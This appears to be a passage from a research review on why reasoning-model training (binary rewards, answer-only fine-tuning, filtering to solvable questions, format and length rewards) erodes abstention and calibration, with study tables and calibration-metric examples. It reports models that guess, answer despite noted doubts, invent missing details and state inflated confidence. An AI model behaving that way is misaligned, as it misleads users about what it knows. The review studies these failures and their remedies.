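R1's training began with fine-tuning on a few thousand worked solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier model, R1-Zero, wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek-AI kept only the readable ones with the right final answer. After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI repeated this process on a larger scale, collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples. Where no program could check an answer, another model compared it with the reference and labelled it "correct" or "incorrect". An "I don't know" would fail either check, so these examples taught the model to respond to problems with an answer. The fine-tuning data also included about 200,000 other examples. Some were factual questions, and a few of those may have contained abstentions.

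In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of answer-only examples, though with short factual questions and small models that don't write long reasoning. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the reference answers in the Natural Questions dataset and trained another with GRPO and a binary reward. The table gives the results, in per cent, on new questions from the same dataset.

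| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on answers | 40.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama, binary reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on answers | 30.1 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning on answers has no explicit penalty for abstaining, but it eliminated abstention as completely as the binary reward did. Qwen's abstention rate fell by 32.5 points, while its rate of right answers rose by 7 points and its rate of wrong answers rose by 25. The content of the examples seems to be responsible, since Llama abstained on 56.8% of the questions when "I don't know" replaced answers the model was unsure of in the fine-tuning data. The binary reward reduced Llama's errors and increased Qwen's, which fits Chen and Li's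 analysis, in which errors rise mainly in models that often abstain before training.

Some developers keep the final answer in a training example even when they have to cut the reasoning. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra included long reasoning examples in pretraining, when its model could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time. Many examples were over 10,000 tokens long, so the team removed the end of the reasoning and kept the answer. This trained the model to go from an unfinished argument straight to a conclusion, though later stages used longer versions of the examples. The team noticed no obvious ill effects, but it cites pass rates on reasoning benchmarks, which a greater readiness to guess wouldn't lower.

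### Questions chosen because they have answers

DeepSeek-AI used roughly 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic for reinforcement learning on reasoning. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. *DAPO* narrowed the format further by having a language model rewrite problems so that every answer is a whole number. One problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. The new version gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. This makes checking more reliable, but it also means that every question in the set is guaranteed to have an answer.

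Other teams explicitly remove questions that a model ought to decline. *Vero* (2026), a recipe for reasoning about images, uses a large model to filter out questions that are ambiguous, unrelated to the image or impossible to verify. Compared with training on unfiltered data, training with this filter raised scores by 1.9 points on spatial and action tasks and lowered them by 0.6 on grounding, counting and search. These scores don't measure abstention, so the comparison can't show whether the filter made the model less willing to decline. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) kept 4,325 of about 20,000 mathematics problems after applying filters that included one for verifiability.

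Such filters remove questions that nobody could answer, but leave many that the particular model can't. How those questions affect abstention depends on their format. R1's data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. If a model guesses at random on a four-option question, at least one of its sixteen rollouts will be right about 99% of the time, or 88% with eight options. Almost every group of rollouts would therefore contain a rewarded guess, and training would make any abstention in the group less likely. A random whole number, by contrast, would seldom match the answer to one of *DAPO*'s problems. Multiple-choice questions are therefore the part of R1's data most likely to have taught guessing directly.

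### Removing questions the model always fails

*DAPO* discards groups with no right answer because they produce no update, and other recipes avoid them too. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, drops questions that the model already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves. Washbourne and colleagues used puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty, set each one to start at a level where the model succeeded about half the time, and made the puzzles easier whenever a whole group failed.

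*Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a more selective filter. The team sampled eight solutions to each problem and removed problems where none of the eight was correct and at least four gave the same wrong answer. This is sensible if agreement suggests that the reference answer is faulty. But where the reference is right, the filter removes the questions on which the model is most consistently wrong. A model that learned to abstain on them would avoid errors that repeated sampling may not reveal.

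Under a binary reward, removing these questions doesn't discourage abstention any further, because abstaining on them would have earned nothing anyway. Gao and colleagues instead reward abstention, giving it +1 and an error −1 when no rollout in the group is right. *DAPO*'s filter counts only right answers, so a developer who adopted this reward but kept the filter would discard every group in which abstention is rewarded. Keeping all these groups is also risky, since Gao and colleagues found that groups containing only errors and abstentions can push a model into abstaining on everything if a fixed ternary reward applies from the start.

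Developers have good reason to keep the filter. When the *DAPO* team added its techniques one at a time, the filter raised the AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain, although the team didn't measure abstention. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter and gives extra weight to rare right answers on hard questions. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) does train on problems that the model never solves, but it uses a stronger model as a teacher and drops any problem that the teacher also fails. It trains the model to solve these problems, which makes sense for mathematics, but never to decline them.

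### Answer boxes and format rewards

The checker in *ReSI-Math* (2026) accepts multiple-choice options, integers, decimals, fractions, radicals, coordinates and symbolic expressions. "I don't know" is none of these, so it receives 0, the same as a wrong answer. *Falcon-H1R* runs a second check on answers that the first one rejects, which can accept a right answer in unusual notation but not an abstention. *ReSI-Math* also trains a model to judge whether a proposed solution is correct, and rewards it for recognising failures. But when the model is solving a problem itself, it gets no reward for abstaining if it judges its own solution to be wrong.

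Format rewards can even make an abstention score worse than an error. R1-Zero's training weighted the format and accuracy rewards equally, and an error and an abstention score the same only if both have the required tags. If the model replied in plain text that the question was unclear, it would lose the format reward and score below a wrong guess that had the tags. *Falcon-H1R* likewise penalizes responses without the expected structure. Models could easily avoid this penalty by learning to abstain in the required format, but it applies to the plain-text reply that would be the natural way to abstain in conversation.

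Accepting "I don't know" as a valid response is not enough to keep a model abstaining. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The prompt allowed "I don't know", and the checker recognised it. When wrong answers and abstentions both earned 0, the trained model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. When errors instead carried a one-point penalty, the trained model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. The run without a penalty needed extra control over format, so the two runs differed slightly in other settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

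### Rollouts cut off by the length limit

A reasoning model sometimes reaches its token limit before it gives an answer. According to *DAPO*, the usual practice is to punish these truncated rollouts, which can penalize sound reasoning for being long. *DAPO* first tried excluding them from the update, and the AIME score rose from 30% to 36%. Excluding them neither rewards nor punishes abstention. *DAPO* later added a gradual penalty for length, which raised the score from 38% to 41%.

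*DAPO* gives a right answer 1 and anything else −1, and its length penalty subtracts up to another point from a response that passes the length limit. An attempt that never finishes can therefore score −2, while a short "I don't know" scores −1. It is rare for a standard recipe to score abstaining above any kind of failed attempt. But a short guess scores 1 if it is right and no worse than abstaining if it is wrong, so a model nearing the length limit still does best by guessing.

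Washbourne and colleagues describe an earlier method that encourages this more directly. When the reasoning approaches the limit, the training program inserts a phrase that ends it and makes the model give a final answer. If that answer happens to be right, the model earns the full reward even though it hadn't finished working. *Falcon-H1R* instead removes most of the problems on which all eight sampled solutions ran past the limit, so the model seldom practises on questions it can't finish.

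### Choosing a version by accuracy

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and need a measure to compare them. *Falcon-H1R* describes the goal of its reinforcement learning as improving pass@1, the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt. Chang and colleagues report pass@1 for every benchmark in their main comparison except two that measure human-style preferences. The *DAPO* team watched accuracy on held-out problems, together with response length, to decide whether a run was going wrong. Pass@1 counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so a checkpoint that had stopped abstaining would look no worse on it.

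Chang and colleagues kept a reasoning stage that lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 90.8% to 88.0% and raised its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%. They clearly did not base that decision on a single accuracy figure, though this is only indirect evidence of how developers choose checkpoints.

Still, models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many errors they make. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of another Qwen model on competition mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model got about 88.6% of the problems right and 11.4% wrong. With a one-point penalty, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong. A developer choosing by accuracy would take the first version, gaining one percentage point of accuracy but accepting nearly twice as many errors. Mohamadi and colleagues instead chose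 checkpoints by their reward on held-out problems, which included the penalty. Other developers could do the same without changing anything else.

### What laboratories disclose about rewarding abstention

R1's training included one reward that could favour declining to answer. For general questions, DeepSeek-AI trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses compared by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-AI instructed V3 that when a prompt is ambiguous, asking for clarification is "more helpful and appropriate" than answering based on assumptions. V3 also had to write its own answer before checking the two responses for mistakes, so "I don't know" might beat a wrong answer if V3 detected the error. But the instruction about clarification concerns unclear questions rather than missing knowledge, and DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only briefly.

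Other frontier laboratories don't publish their reward functions, so it is much harder to say what they reward. In 2025, *DAPO* described key details of how OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, as "concealed". Companies do publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's ranking of no answer above a wrong one, and of the tests they run, such as Anthropic's net score. These publications don't settle whether either company rewards abstention in training.

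Outside tests of finished models can't settle it either. Mohamadi and colleagues gave eleven frontier models questions in grade-school mathematics, medicine and science, and told them they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues, using questions about obscure facts, found that models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, so the type of question probably matters. We would expect a binary reward to produce a near-zero abstention rate, but Gao and colleagues got the same rate by fine-tuning on answers alone, without reinforcement learning.

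## Unanswerable and ill-posed questions after reasoning training

Training on problems that all have answers gives a model no practice at noticing when a question has none. Users often ask such questions without realising it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. A model can't work out the dose through more knowledge or longer reasoning, because the owner hasn't said what the dog weighs.

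### Why a question may not have a usable answer

A definite answer can be the wrong response for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different reply.

| Problem | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | How much of a 5 mg/kg drug should I give my dog? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings |
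| Contradiction | What is the area of a triangle with sides of 2, 3 and 9 cm? | Explain that no such triangle exists |
| No fact to be known | Who will win the 2042 World Cup? | Say that nobody can know yet |
| A fact the model doesn't know | When is Adam Kalai's birthday? | Say "I don't know" and suggest where to look |

A bare "I don't know" suits only the birthday question. It would be an odd answer to the triangle question, since the model can work out that sides of 2 and 3 cm are too short to form a triangle with a 9 cm side. It would also be unhelpful to the dog's owner, who could quickly supply the dog's weight if asked.

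The birthday question is also well formed, and other people could answer it, so the model has to judge its own memory. A model can find missing information, false premises and contradictions by reading the question carefully and comparing it with common knowledge. Step-by-step reasoning should help with that, so it would be surprising if reasoning training made models worse at it. Because these tasks differ, results on faulty questions may not carry over to questions about obscure facts.

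Whether a question is faulty isn't always clear. Shi and colleagues include an altered competition problem in which a polynomial equals 1 at the points 1, 4 and so on up to 3n − 1. Counting up in threes from 1 never reaches 3n − 1, so the condition makes no sense as written. A reader could reasonably take it for a typo and solve the problem the writer seems to have meant, but a grader that accepts only "I don't know" would count the resulting answer as a hallucination.

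Researchers also differ in what they count as abstaining. Shi and colleagues require "I don't know" in the answer box. Kirichenko and colleagues accept clarifying questions, corrected premises and answers with enough caveats. They identify these with a small Llama model, whose labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The two sets of figures are therefore not comparable.

### Abstention before and after reasoning training

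The cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning on solvable problems reduces abstention is still the experiment by Shi and colleagues, because it gave each model the same tests before and after a single training run. Across four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, refusal rates after ordinary training ranged from 0% to 16%, and eleven of the twelve rates were below 10%. However, the models rarely refused before training either, averaging at most about 20% across the three sets.

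AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions but compares finished models. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, on subjects from medicine to moral dilemmas. For its mathematics and science questions, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from well-known benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. The table gives average results for some of the models. "Abstained" is how often the model abstained when it should have, and accuracy covers the answerable questions.

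| Model | Accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B before RLVR | 74% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B after RLVR | 75% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B before RLVR | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B after RLVR | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
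| o1, an OpenAI reasoning model | 80% | 66% |

The reasoning versions of Llama and Qwen got more answerable questions right but abstained less often, by 20 and 28 percentage points respectively. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. OpenAI's o1 had an abstention rate within three points of GPT-4o's, so a reasoning model doesn't have to abstain much less often, although o1 and GPT-4o are not two versions of one model in the way that the Llama and Qwen pairs are.

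Results also depended heavily on the type of question. Models scored close to perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but close to zero on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all the patient's details. A question about the future may be easy to recognise from its wording, while a medical question without patient details still looks like an ordinary exam question.

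DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share a base model, which allows a comparison at full scale. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested both on three sets of unanswerable questions. V3 refused 58%, 72% and 31% of the questions, and R1 refused 52%, 64% and 9%. The largest drop was on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had removed the "I don't know" option from these, so a model had to reject the listed options to abstain. The drop may be partly because R1's training data included thousands of multiple-choice questions that had a right option.

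*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compares instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of models from six families. The researchers warned every model that the question might lack information. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, whereas the instruction-tuned versions, taken together, were better at abstaining. The researchers conclude that reasoning training caused this difference. That is likely, but developers often train the two versions on different data throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training as well as Shi and colleagues' experiment does.

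They also put 24 of the questions to people and analysed the responses of 83 participants. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants. The participants had an easier task, though, because they saw worked examples and then pressed a button to say whether each question was answerable, whereas a model has to depart from the usual form of a reply without being asked to.

### Doubt in the reasoning, then a definite answer

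A model may fail to abstain because it doesn't detect the problem, or because it detects the problem and answers anyway. The second seems to be common. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their grader the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found many more expressions of uncertainty, but the models had still ended with a definite answer, sometimes making up the missing details. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a language model to label each sentence of the reasoning, and found that models usually first mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The models then kept reasoning, and their reasoning was at least as long in total on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

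*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the models' internal activity also reflects whether a problem is solvable, even when the final answer doesn't. It proposes using this signal to stop the reasoning and prompt the model to abstain. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tried the method on a small Qwen model, abstention stayed at 79%, and the model wrongly declined a third of the answerable questions. The signal may be real but too imprecise to act on, at least for a model already warned about missing information.

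Training only on solvable problems could explain why models express doubts about a question but answer it anyway. When every training problem has an answer, a doubt such as "the problem doesn't give the speed" is usually mistaken, so training would reinforce dismissing it, making an assumption and continuing.

But expressions of doubt are not always informative. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning, their grader found more abstentions on answerable questions too, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and check itself repeatedly. They also cut off the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and added "Final Answer:" to s1.1's output before its final reply. The ordinary version of Qwen got no such cue, so some of the 28-point gap may come from the test procedure.

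### When "I don't know" is the right answer

A right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention only if abstaining never counts as right. Shi and colleagues gave 1 point for "I don't know" on unanswerable problems and 0 for any other answer. They kept the usual right-or-wrong reward for answerable problems, so the only change was that "I don't know" became the correct answer to some problems.

This affects other questions too if the model can't tell which ones are unanswerable. Let u be the share of unanswerable questions in training and q the chance that the model's answer is right when the question has one. A model that always answers earns (1 − u)q on average, and a model that always abstains earns u. Abstaining is therefore the better policy when

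q < u/(1 − u).

With 1% unanswerable questions, this threshold is about 0.01, so always abstaining earns more reward than always answering only if the model is almost never right. The threshold rises to 0.11 with 10% unanswerable questions and 0.43 with 30%. At 60% it is 1.5, so always abstaining earns more even if the model can solve every answerable problem. The best policy is still to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but a general tendency to abstain earns more reward as the share of unanswerable questions grows.

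The results broadly fit this calculation. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, replacing 1% of the problems made little difference, while replacing 10% raised refusals of unanswerable word problems to between 79% and 85% in three of the four models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 4% at that level. When the share was 30%, it refused about 90%, averaged over the three sets. The formula doesn't predict that this model would need a larger share. A likely reason is that it seldom wrote "I don't know" to begin with, so training had little to reinforce.

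The 10% mix lowered accuracy by up to five points on grade-school problems and by three to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems. At 50%, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answerable problems fell from about 36% to 25%. Shi and colleagues had o3-mini write the unanswerable versions, and about 13% of the sample they checked by hand were not proper unanswerable problems. Some of the training therefore rewarded the model for declining questions it could have answered.

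Tsvilodub and colleagues trained on a much larger share of unanswerable questions, about 60%. Their main proposal is a reward that also penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has identified the missing information. For comparison, they trained with an accuracy-only reward, which counted abstaining as correct on the unanswerable questions. On AbstentionBench, the accuracy-only reward raised abstention from 46% to 73% on questions that were subjective or had a false premise, and from 69% to 85% on the other unanswerable questions. With their proposed reward, abstention reached only 61% and 77%, respectively.

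A right-or-wrong reward can thus improve abstention considerably. This is consistent with the argument about guessing, which assumes that an abstention always scores 0. The gains may also include some general readiness to decline, as expected from the 60% mix. Accuracy fell from 64% to 56% on answerable questions of the subjective and false-premise type, and from 72% to 69% on the other answerable questions. With the more elaborate reward, accuracy on both groups stayed about the same.

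### Rewarding the explanation as well as the refusal

"I don't know" doesn't tell the user what information is missing, so Liang and colleagues also rewarded the explanation. One of their examples gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but gives no information about y. A model that declines because the equation for x is unclear is right to abstain, but for the wrong reason. "I don't know" on an unanswerable question earned 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation identified the real problem. The model lost a point for abstaining on an answerable question.

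They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 examples that included abstentions, then applied GRPO with roughly 30% unanswerable questions. The table shows the results on their own test, in per cent. "Explained" means the model refused and correctly identified what was wrong.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrongly declined | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: explained |
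|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Full training, no penalty for wrong abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

Liang and colleagues say their method preserves performance on answerable questions, and it does, compared with the starting model. But the model trained without unanswerable questions got ten percentage points more of the answerable ones right, and about ten points more wrong, because it almost never declined to answer. If one point were deducted for each wrong answer, the two models would score nearly the same on answerable questions. The fully trained model did much better on unanswerable ones.

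Most of the test questions come from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples, so the rise from 9% to 68% probably overstates the general improvement. On two benchmarks not used in training, refusals rose from 30% to 40% on one and from 82% to 91% on the other.

### Reinforcement learning, question mix, longer reasoning or imitation

Reasoning training usually changes several things at once, and any of them could be what reduces abstention.

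Reinforcement learning by itself doesn't explain the loss. Shi and colleagues used the same algorithm on the same models, and refusals rose when the training included enough unanswerable problems and fell when it didn't. In AbstentionBench, the Tülu models lost only one or two points during RLVR. That stage barely changed their accuracy either, so the result is weak evidence about the much heavier training behind a model such as R1.

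The largest drops in AbstentionBench come from models that had no reinforcement learning of their own. R1 Distill Llama is Llama fine-tuned on examples generated with R1, and s1.1 is Qwen fine-tuned on about a thousand of R1's solutions. As in the fine-tuning experiments by Gao and colleagues, the effect seems to depend on whether the examples include any abstentions. DeepSeek-AI required its reasoning examples to end in a right answer, whereas Liang and colleagues included abstentions in theirs, and their model refused more unanswerable questions after fine-tuning.

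The evidence against long reasoning is weaker. Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved its accuracy, while abstention stayed about the same on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Raising o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects. Tsvilodub and colleagues provide a better test, because they changed length and abstention separately. With their accuracy-only reward, reasoning on unanswerable questions shortened only slightly, from about 1,260 tokens to 1,170, but abstention rose sharply. Adding a length penalty cut the reasoning to about 240 tokens and produced almost the same abstention rates. Long reasoning may give a model more chances to reach an unjustified answer, but it doesn't prevent abstention in a model that has learned to abstain.

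The mix of training questions best explains these results, whether a model learns from rewards or from examples. Liang and colleagues' run without unanswerable questions supports this, but it isn't a clean test of an ordinary binary reward because it kept the one-point penalty for "I don't know". The question mix may not explain every case, including o1, which kept most of its abstention. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training questions, so it is unclear whether they included unanswerable ones or whether later preference training restored the abstention.

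### How recent frontier models fare

Many of the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models do well on solvable questions but abstain on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lack essential information. In the paper's experiments, plain reinforcement learning made models detect missing information and abstain more often, but they still often answered after detecting that information was missing.

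Making models larger is unlikely to solve this. In AbstentionBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the relevant questions, the 70-billion version on 64% and the 405-billion version on 68%.

Instructions help more, and they need no training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system message describing when a model should not answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant increase in wrongly declined questions. Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, and their 3-billion-parameter starting model went from refusing 9% of unanswerable questions to 59%. The same examples did not raise the refusal rate of a 7-billion-parameter version, which stayed at about 46%. Tsvilodub and colleagues also explicitly told the reasoning models they compared with people to abstain if information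 was missing.

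## Overconfidence in reasoning chains and stated certainty

A model that answers a question it should have declined can still warn the reader by stating low confidence. A binary reward doesn't encourage this, because it scores only the final answer and not the stated confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, by contrast, forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability.

A right-or-wrong reward neither penalizes nor rewards overstated confidence. It can therefore explain why training fails to correct overconfidence, but not why models' stated confidence is too high instead of too low.

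### How indifference could turn into overconfidence

Models may already be overconfident before they are trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three off-the-shelf reasoning models and recorded the confidence stated in each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones. A binary reward would not correct this. But these models had already been fully trained, so earlier reward training may have contributed to their overconfidence.

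Training could also raise confidence because confidence and correctness tend to be correlated. Suppose a model states its confidence in each of eight rollouts, four of which are right. Under GRPO, each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all four right rollouts state 95%, while two of the wrong ones state 95% and two state 80%, the six 95% rollouts have a combined advantage of +2 and the two 80% rollouts −2. The update therefore makes 95% more likely, and unless the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it will state 95% more often for both. Phrases such as "I'm sure" in the reasoning could become more common in the same way, even if nobody asks for a number during training.

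Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use the same correlation to prove that, in an overconfident model, changes that raise accuracy conflict with changes that improve calibration. They also make the stronger claim that overconfidence is a structural consequence of the reward, because any optimal model puts all its probability on a single right response. This doesn't follow, because if a question has two right responses, a model that writes each half the time also earns the full reward.

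Finally, confidence may carry over from one subject to another. A model that improves a lot on its training questions should become more confident about them, but if it becomes equally confident in subjects where it hasn't improved, it is overconfident there. Calibration should then get worse mainly outside the training subject, which researchers can test by comparing a model before and after training.

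### Three ways to score stated confidence

Researchers usually ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage after it answers, though some offer named levels such as "almost certain". *CALIBER* (2026) argues that this single figure has to capture different forms of uncertainty, and it asks for confidence both before and after the reasoning.

Three measures of stated confidence are common. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighting each band by its number of answers. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong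 one, with ties counting as half. A model whose stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right has an AUROC of 0.5.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 70%. Four of the first five are right, but only one of the second five is.

- The gaps are 0.1 in the 90% band and 0.5 in the 70% band, so the ECE is 0.30.
- The squared errors are 0.01 for each of the four right answers at 90%, 0.81 for the wrong one, 0.09 for the right answer at 70% and 0.49 for each of the four wrong ones. They total 2.9, so the Brier score is 0.29.
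- There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and the same confidence in 8, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80.

The table shows how the scores change if the model gives the same ten answers but states different confidences.

| Confidence in the two groups of five | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
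| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% for all ten | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that states 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time has a perfect ECE, but its AUROC is no better than chance because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model that always states 100% goes from 50% right to 80% right, its ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.20, although its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

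### The same models before and after training

In three studies, researchers trained models with right-or-wrong rewards and then asked the models for their confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one copy of the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 multi-paragraph questions from HotpotQA and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics.

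| Study and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA (training subject) | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Same model, six other sets | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics (training subject) | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Same model, five other sets | 48% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
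| Ma and colleagues, mathematics (training subject) | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics (training subject) | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Same model, eight other sets | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

Every time, calibration error fell in the training subject and rose in other subjects, as carry-over would produce. AUROC stayed about the same or got worse, so the fall in calibration error doesn't mean that the models learned to judge their answers.

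The clearest case is the HotpotQA model, whose scores after training match those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. At 63% accuracy, such a model would have an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Before training, the HotpotQA model's average stated confidence was at most about 93%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE. Its calibration on HotpotQA therefore improved only because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. On the other six datasets, accuracy didn't rise as much as confidence, so calibration got worse.

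However, most of the overconfidence was there before this training. Outside the training subject, the binary reward added only about a tenth of the final ECE. The tests cover only Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Ma and colleagues conclude that right-or-wrong rewards make overconfidence worse, but their evidence depends on how they measure confidence. They report a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy. After training, it rose from 0.31 to 0.36 when they took confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 when the model stated its confidence. By their formula, this error can't exceed ECE, yet the trained model's probability-based ECE is 0.25, so the published figures must come from some other calculation.

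Two other papers report similar results. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that the smaller Qwen3-4B is well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but that reinforcement learning and a form of preference training make its calibration worse. In programming, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that a model trained with GRPO repeats the same few confidence values whether its answers are right or wrong.

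### Rewarding accurate confidence

If indifference to stated confidence is part of the problem, rewarding accurate confidence should help. Damani and colleagues tested this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Its reward is

r = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

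On HotpotQA, this reward produced an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the binary reward, with almost the same accuracy (62% and 63%). On the other six datasets, the ECE was 0.21 with this reward and 0.46 with the binary reward. Telling the binary-reward model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped far less, lowering its ECE only to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on the others.

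The method doesn't restore abstention. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence, it gets a reward of 0. A guess with probability p of being right, stated with accurate confidence, gets p² on average, which is higher whenever p is above 0. A model trained this way should still answer every question, but state low confidence when it is guessing.

RLCR may also reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 40% for one trained with the binary reward, while Wang and colleagues found no average loss across eight mathematics tests. Wang and colleagues did find that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states that value, so a model that almost never states 30% has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. After RLCR training, their model's accuracy was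 39 percentage points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. Fine-tuning the model before RLCR on examples covering the full range of confidence reduced its ECE outside mathematics from 0.31 to 0.18.

### Evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a very different conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same underlying models on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC alike.

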